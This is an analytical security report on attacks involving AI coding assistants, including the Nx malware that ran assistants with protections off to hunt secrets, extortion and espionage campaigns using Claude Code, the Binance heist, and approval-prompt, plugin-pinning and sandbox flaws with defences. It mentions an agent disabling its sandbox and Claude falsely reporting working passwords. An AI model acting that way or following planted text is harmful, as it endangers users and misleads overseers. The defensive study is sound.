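Some people received a malicious version of Nx without choosing to update. According to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, Nx's developers discovered during the night that their own Visual Studio Code extension had been installing the malicious versions automatically.

JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) found that the malware started from a script that npm runs as soon as someone installs the package, which is a conventional method. Unusually, the script then looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q and prompted them to search the computer for files worth stealing. It ran them with a setting that switched off their normal protections. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025), which rates the compromise 9.6 out of 10 for severity, adds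 that the malware posted what it collected to GitHub under the victim's account. Many of these collections were public, so other criminals could copy them.

The AI search worked unevenly. The attackers wrote four versions of their request, and Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes their revisions, such as excluding common source-code files to make the search faster. Okta considers it a weakness of AI tools that users often have to ask several times in different ways. It also cites tests by the researcher McCarty in which agents sometimes ignored their guardrails and went ahead. An attacker with thousands of victims can tolerate this inconsistency because each machine where the search works is a gain.

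Wiz, a cloud security company, found that the stolen material included more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of working cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 files. On 28 August the attackers began using the GitHub tokens to log in to victims' accounts and make their private repositories public. Hive Pro's *s1ngularity Nx Supply Chain Attack* reports that this exposed over 6,700 private repositories.

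*The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a blog post, gives higher totals of 2,180 accounts and 7,200 repositories. Its subtitle attributes all 2,180 to the developers' "own AI assistants", which exaggerates the assistants' role. Hive Pro describes malware that used the AI tools but also collected GitHub and npm tokens, and the attackers needed only the GitHub tokens to open the private repositories. INCIBE describes the entire attack without mentioning AI.

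An ordinary script could therefore have done most of the damage, and could also have searched for wallets and keys in their usual places. A language model might recognise a valuable file with an unexpected name or location, including the settings files where assistants save passwords. Using a model also lets the malware contain less search code, which might make it harder for a scanner to spot. But the method is slow and works only on machines that have one of the tools installed.

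Nx's developers revoked the publishing tokens, removed automatic installation from their extension and required two-factor authentication for all their packages. They also began requiring the team's approval before outside contributors' automated workflows could run. These changes all address how the malware got onto people's computers, which was the right thing to fix whether or not the malware used AI.

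### The extortion campaign

The Amazon Q intruder and the Nx attackers wanted to use other people's assistants, but Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a criminal who used Claude Code as a customer. In July, the criminal attacked at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal stole personal and financial records and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000.

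The campaign began with Claude Code scanning thousands of VPN endpoints, the servers through which staff connect to an organisation from outside, to find vulnerable ones. It then helped the attacker collect passwords and move further into the victims' networks. The attacker kept their preferred methods in a rules file that the assistant consulted as it worked. Claude also made some decisions, such as which data to copy. It worked out ransom amounts from the victims' financial records and wrote alarming ransom notes.

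The assistant did a large part of the work in this campaign. Criminals had carried out every step before, using scanning software, stolen passwords and people to read the stolen files. But it takes time and some skill to read a victim's financial records, decide what the victim can afford, and keep 17 attacks going at once. Anthropic argued that one person with an AI agent could now have the effect of a whole criminal team. That seems plausible, although the company had no similar campaign without AI for comparison. It reported the ransom demands but not how much the victims paid.

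Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier to detect this kind of activity and passed technical details to the authorities. It could do this because the attacker was its customer. In the Nx attack, banning accounts would have affected the victims instead, as it does when criminals resell stolen access.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a second campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Its members told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity company and were testing defences. Real testers make the same request, so a model has difficulty telling them from attackers. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. This estimate doesn't measure how much of the work was useful. Claude sometimes claimed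 to have found passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the group had to check its results.

### Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in less than four hours. The company published its first findings on 3 November, and Markovic (2026) quotes them at length in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist*.

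The attackers had started in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets was looking for a popular AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers knew what the engineer did and who else worked on the wallets.

In September they approached another engineer through a job-hunting platform. They posed as a company that did not exist, held several interviews, and gave the engineer a coding test that involved downloading a project onto a work computer. The project contained malware that Binance's security software failed to detect. On 20 October the attackers used this computer and "an internal Binance AI tool" to take control of two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the engineer from June, and it held a token for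 starting new programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later, they used that token to run a script against the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets.

Binance has not disclosed what the AI tool was. It may have been a coding assistant, an agent for managing servers or an office chatbot. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, which follows the company's updates closely, notes that the report doesn't explain how the attackers used the tool to reach the other computers. The tool may already have had access to those machines, or it may have passed on text that misled its users or other agents. These possibilities call for different defences. If the tool had too much access, Binance should restrict its permissions, but if the attackers misled it with planted text, other companies' assistants could have the same weakness.

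Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* reports that Binance is withholding technical details that criminals could use to plan new attacks, and that the findings will go through an independent review. This precaution is reasonable, but outsiders cannot judge how much the tool contributed to the attack until the review is published.

News reports have sometimes overstated the tool's role. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, begins by saying that the hackers used the tool "to take control of the exchange's wallets". According to the article's more precise timeline, the tool helped them reach two developers' systems, and they used stolen credentials to attack the wallets.

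In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element in the attack was the victim's AI tool, whether or not the attackers had AI of their own. The other steps were a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, none of which, in Segal's words, "required a model". Segal thinks security experts have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI, but too little time asking what hackers can do with their victims' AI tools.

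The argument is right about most of the attack. Markovic reports that the FBI blames the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that also stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. North Korea denies responsibility for the Binance theft. No hijacked AI tool was reported to have played a part in the Bybit theft, so the group evidently knows how to rob an exchange without one. Once its malware was running on a work computer, it could have tried to reach other engineers with stolen passwords or a message that seemed to come from a colleague. It is impossible to tell whether that would have worked, because the AI tool may have offered a route that the attackers couldn't otherwise have found.

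Segal goes too far in calling the tool the only novelty. The attackers also used a fairly recent feature of the Ethereum cryptocurrency to give their own program partial control of a wallet. Onchain Diary reports that Binance had to devise a new procedure to cancel that control, because no single key could do it. Segal also calls the theft the first large incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's AI. The Nx attack had raised it fourteen months earlier, though its losses were much harder to measure in monetary terms. Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in publicizing fake interviews, but the argument about the tool draws attention away from them.

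By 3 November, Binance's partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen money, though this does not mean it had been recovered. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. It also rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*.

### What companies leave out

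Almost everything known about these attacks comes from companies with an interest in how they are reported. AWS and Binance have customers to reassure, and the companies that analysed Nx sell protection against such attacks. Anthropic can see what a criminal typed into Claude, but much less of what happened on the victim's network. It named none of the 17 organisations, so outsiders cannot easily check its account. Some security researchers criticised its November report for giving them no technical evidence to examine. The companies that analysed Nx could check each other's findings more easily, because the malicious packages and much of the stolen data were public and several of them could study the same material.

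Companies' first statements about an attack are especially unreliable. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, mentions an engineer's compromised laptop but no AI tool. Anyone who classified the attack that day would have recorded it as an ordinary intrusion. Other companies may never publish a second report, so some attacks that involved an assistant are probably recorded as something else. People could also blame an AI tool for an attack caused by a badly chosen permission, because the AI tool is more newsworthy.

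Failed attacks are seldom reported. Binance is a partial exception. It disclosed that it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, including fake interviews and malicious software disguised as popular developer tools. This number is hard to interpret, because attackers can gain something even from an attack that is stopped. In June the company detected an infection, replaced the computer and reset the passwords, which most security teams would call a success, but the attackers still got the names they needed for their next attempt.

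Four successful or nearly successful attacks can't give an attack success rate without a count of failures. Nakibly and Babo's search of GitHub for planted instructions counts attempts, but it can't show how many agents on private machines followed the instructions.

The four cases were also unusually easy to discover. The Amazon Q intruder talked to a journalist, the Nx malware posted stolen files in public, the extortionist had to contact the victims to be paid, and Binance could hardly have hidden the loss of $6.3 billion. An attacker who gets an assistant to add a weakness to one company's code has a strong reason to stay quiet. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack many times, and its absence from the four cases is only weak evidence that it isn't happening.

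Researchers could still answer some of the open questions by experiment. For Nx, they could run the malware on isolated copies of the same computer, with and without the AI tools installed, and count the additional secrets the tools find. For Binance, they would first need to know what the tool was.

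## Developer approval and isolation as safeguards

The Nx malware ran its victims' AI tools with their normal protections switched off. The most familiar of these is the approval prompt, in which an assistant describes its next action and waits for the developer to agree. Vendors rely heavily on that agreement. GitHub writes in its bug bounty rules, "Copilot proposes; you decide," and holds that the outcome of accepting or running a change follows from the developer's decision.

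### Where GitHub draws the line

GitHub pays nothing for a report that only shows planted text influencing Copilot's output, even if people couldn't see the text. A report may qualify if the influence has a concrete effect on security. For example, the attacker might gain extra permissions, obtain data from another repository (as in CamoLeak), or cause an action without the confirmation it normally requires.

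GitHub applies similar rules to the Copilot agent that runs on its servers. GitHub considers it normal for anyone who may assign tasks in a repository to direct the agent, and for a bug report to influence what the agent does there. It wants to be told if an agent reaches a repository, secret or network resource outside its assignment, or if an agent's work gets without review onto a protected branch, a version of the code that nobody may change without a required review.

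There is a good case for this division of responsibility. Prompt injection may never be completely fixed, so researchers could keep sending GitHub new examples of influenced output without helping it repair anything. A crossed boundary is easier to verify and can usually be fixed. Developers, unlike GitHub, also know what they asked for, and software teams already expect people to review one another's changes. The rules determine only what GitHub rewards, so it can still address other problems. For example, it added its warning about hidden Unicode text after telling Pillar Security that users were responsible for reviewing suggestions.

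The first argument against relying on developer approval is that agents ask for it too often. Suppose an agent asks 50 times a day. Over 240 working days, its user answers 12,000 requests, nearly all of them harmless, and learns to approve them by habit. Vendors know that people tire of these requests. Visual Studio Code lets the agent read files without asking because, GitHub's researcher explains, asking about every action would be tedious. The popularity of Claude Code's "don't ask again" button suggests that users want even fewer prompts.

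Attackers can also target approval prompts. GitHub credits Johann Rehberger with finding that planted text could lead Copilot's agent to edit a settings file so that the editor automatically approved the agent's later actions. Read-only labels are also weak protection. GitHub runs a server that gives outside AI tools access to its data, and some of the server's functions are labeled "read-only". GitHub describes these labels in its rules as advice to the AI tool's software and doesn't enforce them. An assistant that skips its approval prompt for "read-only" actions therefore relies on the labels being accurate.

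A more basic objection is that a developer can read every prompt carefully and still approve the wrong thing. Researchers published three examples in the summer of 2026.

### GhostApproval

In July, Wiz's *GhostApproval* described a flaw in six coding assistants. The researchers prepared a project where one file looked like ordinary settings but was a shortcut to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. When a developer asked the assistant to set up the project, it followed the project's instructions and changed the sensitive file. An attacker could use this to get lasting access to the machine.

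The assistants failed at different points:

| Product | Did it ask before changing the file? | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes, but it showed only the harmless name | Anthropic rejected the report; newer versions show a warning |
| Cursor | Yes, but it showed only the harmless name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | Yes, but it showed only the harmless name | Fixed on 22 May |
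| Amazon Q Developer | No, it offered an undo button afterwards | Fixed on 27 May |
| Windsurf | No, it offered to accept or reject the change afterwards | Acknowledged, with no fix |
| Augment | No | Acknowledged, with no fix |

Augment also read a file outside the project through a shortcut and displayed the test credentials in it, again without asking. Mascellino (2026) notes in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* that the silence from Augment and Windsurf left their users potentially exposed.

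The three products that did not ask first would fail GitHub's test, since a change took effect without confirmation. GitHub's Copilot was not among the six products Wiz examined. The other three are harder to judge because the developer did confirm an edit, but the prompt did not show the file's real location. In Claude Code, Wiz saw that the model's written reasoning had identified where the shortcut led, but the software around the model then gave the developer the harmless name when asking for approval.

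Anthropic answered that the case was outside its threat model, the list of dangers a product is meant to withstand, because the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder when they started Claude Code and had then approved the edit. Anthropic and Microsoft gave the same reasoning for rejecting the EMBRACE reports. This reasoning would be convincing if the prompt had named the right file. But a developer who trusts a folder hasn't agreed to changes outside it, and can't weigh a risk that the prompt leaves out.

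Anthropic and Wiz also disagree about when Anthropic added a warning about such shortcuts. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that it had done so in version 2.1.32, on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, and says that versions from 2.1.173 onward give the warning. Neither company explains the discrepancy, but perhaps the early warning didn't cover the situation Wiz tested.

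Wiz sells software that detects this kind of attack, but vendors can follow its advice without buying that software. It recommends that an assistant work out a file's real location before asking for approval, warn the developer if that location is outside the project, and write nothing until the developer has answered. These small changes would let the developer see which file will be changed and refuse before it happens.

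### The clean-looking repository

Even an accurate approval prompt may not give the developer enough information to spot an attack. In the demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team, a routine fix for a setup error led Claude Code to run a hidden command. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) report in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* that nobody had to approve a suspicious command; the one that started the attack looked like a routine setup step. A careful developer who saw it in a prompt would probably have approved it. Afterwards, the terminal showed only two bland lines about the setup.

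The attacker kept the harmful command outside the project and could replace it at any time without leaving a trace in the project's history, so reviewing the project would reveal little about what it would do later. But the code that fetched the outside text and ran it was in a project file, and a reviewer who read that file closely could have objected without knowing what the text would be. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go a little too far when they conclude that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch the attack.

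Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will run, including any scripts it starts and anything those scripts download. This would have exposed the attack, but it would be hard to do in general. A typical project installs many packages, each with its own code, and a prompt listing all of it would be too long to read. The harmful command could also change between the preview and the run unless the agent ran the exact copy it had shown. Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate and mention no reply from Anthropic.

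### Plugin4Shell

Some teams try to make fewer decisions by reviewing an add-on once and then using only that version. Coding agents accept add-ons called plugins, which developers install from online catalogues called marketplaces. To stop a plugin from changing after review, the marketplace can pin it by recording a 40-character code that identifies one exact version.

On 17 September, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that this protection had failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the place where a plugin's code was stored could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. That person might be a dishonest author, a new owner, or someone who had stolen the author's password. Constantin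 (2026) says in *Plugin4Shell* that the fix is one extra check that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ.

AIR, a security company, found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Product | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
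| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix found |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

Anthropic fixed the flaw quickly, but Digital Matters found no mention of it in the nine release notes for that version of Claude Code. OpenAI's list of changes does mention the new check. None of the four vendors had published a security advisory by 18 September, so a company that updates its tools only for known security reasons had no official notice to act on.

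The developer, or the marketplace acting for the developer, had made a sound decision about one version of the plugin, but the agent ran another, so reading prompts more carefully would not have helped. GitHub tells users in its documentation that later changes to a plugin's storage cannot affect a pinned installation. Under GitHub's own bounty rules, running unreviewed code in place of reviewed code appears to cross a boundary, which makes the lack of a fix for Copilot harder to defend than GitHub's refusal to pay for reports of influenced output.

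AIR sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were not affected, and its headline refers to millions of affected agents. But AIR also explains that a marketplace could block the main form of the attack by accepting only plugins stored on GitHub, because GitHub rejects a step this form needs. Plugins already stored there should therefore have been safe from this form, though the headline doesn't separate them from the rest. The form that affected Gemini CLI did not face this obstacle.

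AIR also calls this the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, meaning a flaw in how add-ons reach their users, but its own earlier research makes that doubtful. AIR had already found 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, that outsiders could take over by acquiring the places where the skills' code was stored. The industry responded to that problem with pinning.

Companies that use Copilot can limit the risk by deciding where plugins may come from. In May, GitHub (2026) introduced a preview that lets administrators define the plugin marketplaces for everyone who uses Copilot's command-line tool. This moves the decision from individual developers to a few people who have time to check, but it can't fix the pin itself.

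### Controls that work when nobody is watching

A control that doesn't depend on attention holds even after the developer has approved something harmful, or after the model has followed a planted instruction. The following table shows what the main ones can do about the three kinds of misuse:

| Control | Backdoors | Leaks of private data | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted mode | Limits them until the developer trusts the project | Limits them until the developer trusts the project | No effect |
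| Limits on files and network access | Protect files outside the project | Limit what an agent can read and where it can send it | No effect |
| Sandbox | Protects the computer, but not the project's code | Protects secrets kept outside it | No effect |
| Protected branches | Hold back a harmful change until someone reviews it | No effect | No effect |
| Secret scanning | No effect | Catches secrets it recognises | No effect |

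Developer approval and isolation are less useful against harmful content than against backdoors and data leaks, because the user wants the content, can often switch these controls off, and has the text as soon as the agent writes it. Preventing it therefore depends on the vendor's refusals and filters.

Visual Studio Code can open an unfamiliar project in Restricted Mode, which stops the project's tasks from running automatically, ignores some of its settings and disables some extensions. GitHub recommends this mode for any project that a developer doesn't fully trust yet. It is a good way to read the code first, and it would have prevented Copilot from acting on a trap like Wiz's or 0DIN's. But it also disables Copilot's chat extension, so a developer who wants the assistant's help has to trust the project first. Gal Weizman pointed out this weakness in the EMBRACE research.

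**Limits on files and network access.** GitHub says Visual Studio Code no longer lets the agent edit files outside the project. This limit has to apply to a file's real location, or a shortcut will get past it, as happened in GhostApproval and RoguePilot. A company can also let the agent contact only the servers it needs. With that limit, the hidden command in 0DIN's attack might still have arrived, but it could not have connected the computer to the attacker's server.

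Limiting what the agent can access also helps. eWeek suggests running it under a separate account with fewer permissions than the developer has, keeping secrets where it can't read them, and recording what it does. The record doesn't prevent an attack, but a team can use it afterward to work out which keys to replace.

For large companies, it matters who controls these limits. In August, GitHub (2026) gave administrators central control over which plugins and outside services Copilot may use in JetBrains editors, and whether its permission prompts can be bypassed. A developer can't loosen a rule that the company's server enforces, and a planted instruction can't loosen it just by changing a file on the developer's machine.

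A sandbox applies file and network limits to everything the agent runs. For Visual Studio Code, GitHub suggests using either Codespaces or a container that separates the agent's commands from the rest of the developer's computer. In September 2026, GitHub announced a sandbox for Copilot in JetBrains that companies can manage centrally (*Enterprise managed sandbox in Copilot for JetBrains*, 2026).

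Sandboxes are the best protection against attacks like 0DIN's, which aim to control the developer's computer. With a sandbox, an attacker would reach only the container and its contents. Those contents can still be valuable. RoguePilot, for example, stole a token from within a codespace. A sandbox also has to let the agent edit the project, so it can't keep a backdoor out of the code.

Sandboxes can also fail. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* on weaknesses in the sandboxes of leading coding agents. These weaknesses arise when software outside the sandbox reads what the agent produced inside it. Developers can hardly avoid this, because they use the sandbox to produce files that they will open elsewhere. In the EMBRACE test of Cursor, the agent turned its sandbox off. A sandbox protects much better if the agent cannot change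 the sandbox's settings.

**Protected branches** are the main barrier against backdoors in shared code. GitHub applies the same branch rules to its agent's changes as to any other contributor's, so a team that requires a review gets one whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The rule guarantees that someone approves the change, but not that they notice a disguised weakness, and passing tests may falsely reassure them. Still, reviewing the finished change once is a better use of attention than answering 50 approval prompts during the work, particularly if the reviewer is not the person who gave the agent the task. However, this review comes too late to stop the agent from leaking data while it works.

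Secret scanning can stop a developer or agent from publishing a key by accident, and nobody has to make a judgment until the scanner finds something. It does not detect data that an agent sends directly to an attacker's server, and it can miss some secrets in published files, as Apiiro's test showed.

These controls limit the damage after a model has been misled. GitHub is also looking for ways to make a model less likely to be misled without relying on its judgment. Its researcher mentions experiments with tracking where information came from, so that the software can block a risky action based on a stranger's text. The researcher also mentions experiments with dividing the work between two models. Usually in this design, one model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and the other has the tools but never sees the text. Both approaches could restrict useful work, since developers often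 want an agent to read a stranger's bug report and fix the bug.

### Official advice

In October 2024 the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, published joint guidance called *AI Coding Assistants*. It already covered leaked inputs, poisoned models and indirect prompt injection. The main safeguard it recommended was human oversight. Developers should check generated code and be able to reproduce it, and companies should enlarge their quality and security teams to match the extra output. Companies should also analyse the risks before they introduce an assistant. This advice suits a tool that suggests code and waits for the developer to act. It is sensible for agents too, but checking the finished code may be too late if the agent has already run a harmful command.

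OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, focuses more on limiting what the agent can do. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. OWASP recommends removing the excess and having other systems check whether each action is allowed, instead of leaving that decision to the model. It reserves human approval for actions with serious consequences. People are more likely to read approval requests when they are rare. A separate OWASP list for agents, published in December 2025, includes attacks that exploit people's trust in an agent, which means an attacker may target the person who approves its actions.

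The British NCSC's later article on prompt injection takes a similar position, advising designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the consequences with ordinary safeguards outside the model. This differs significantly from the French and German agencies' 2024 advice, which mainly asked developers to check what the assistant had written. Checking the code is still the better protection against backdoors, which a sandbox does not remove, but safeguards outside the model do more to protect private data and the developer's own computer.
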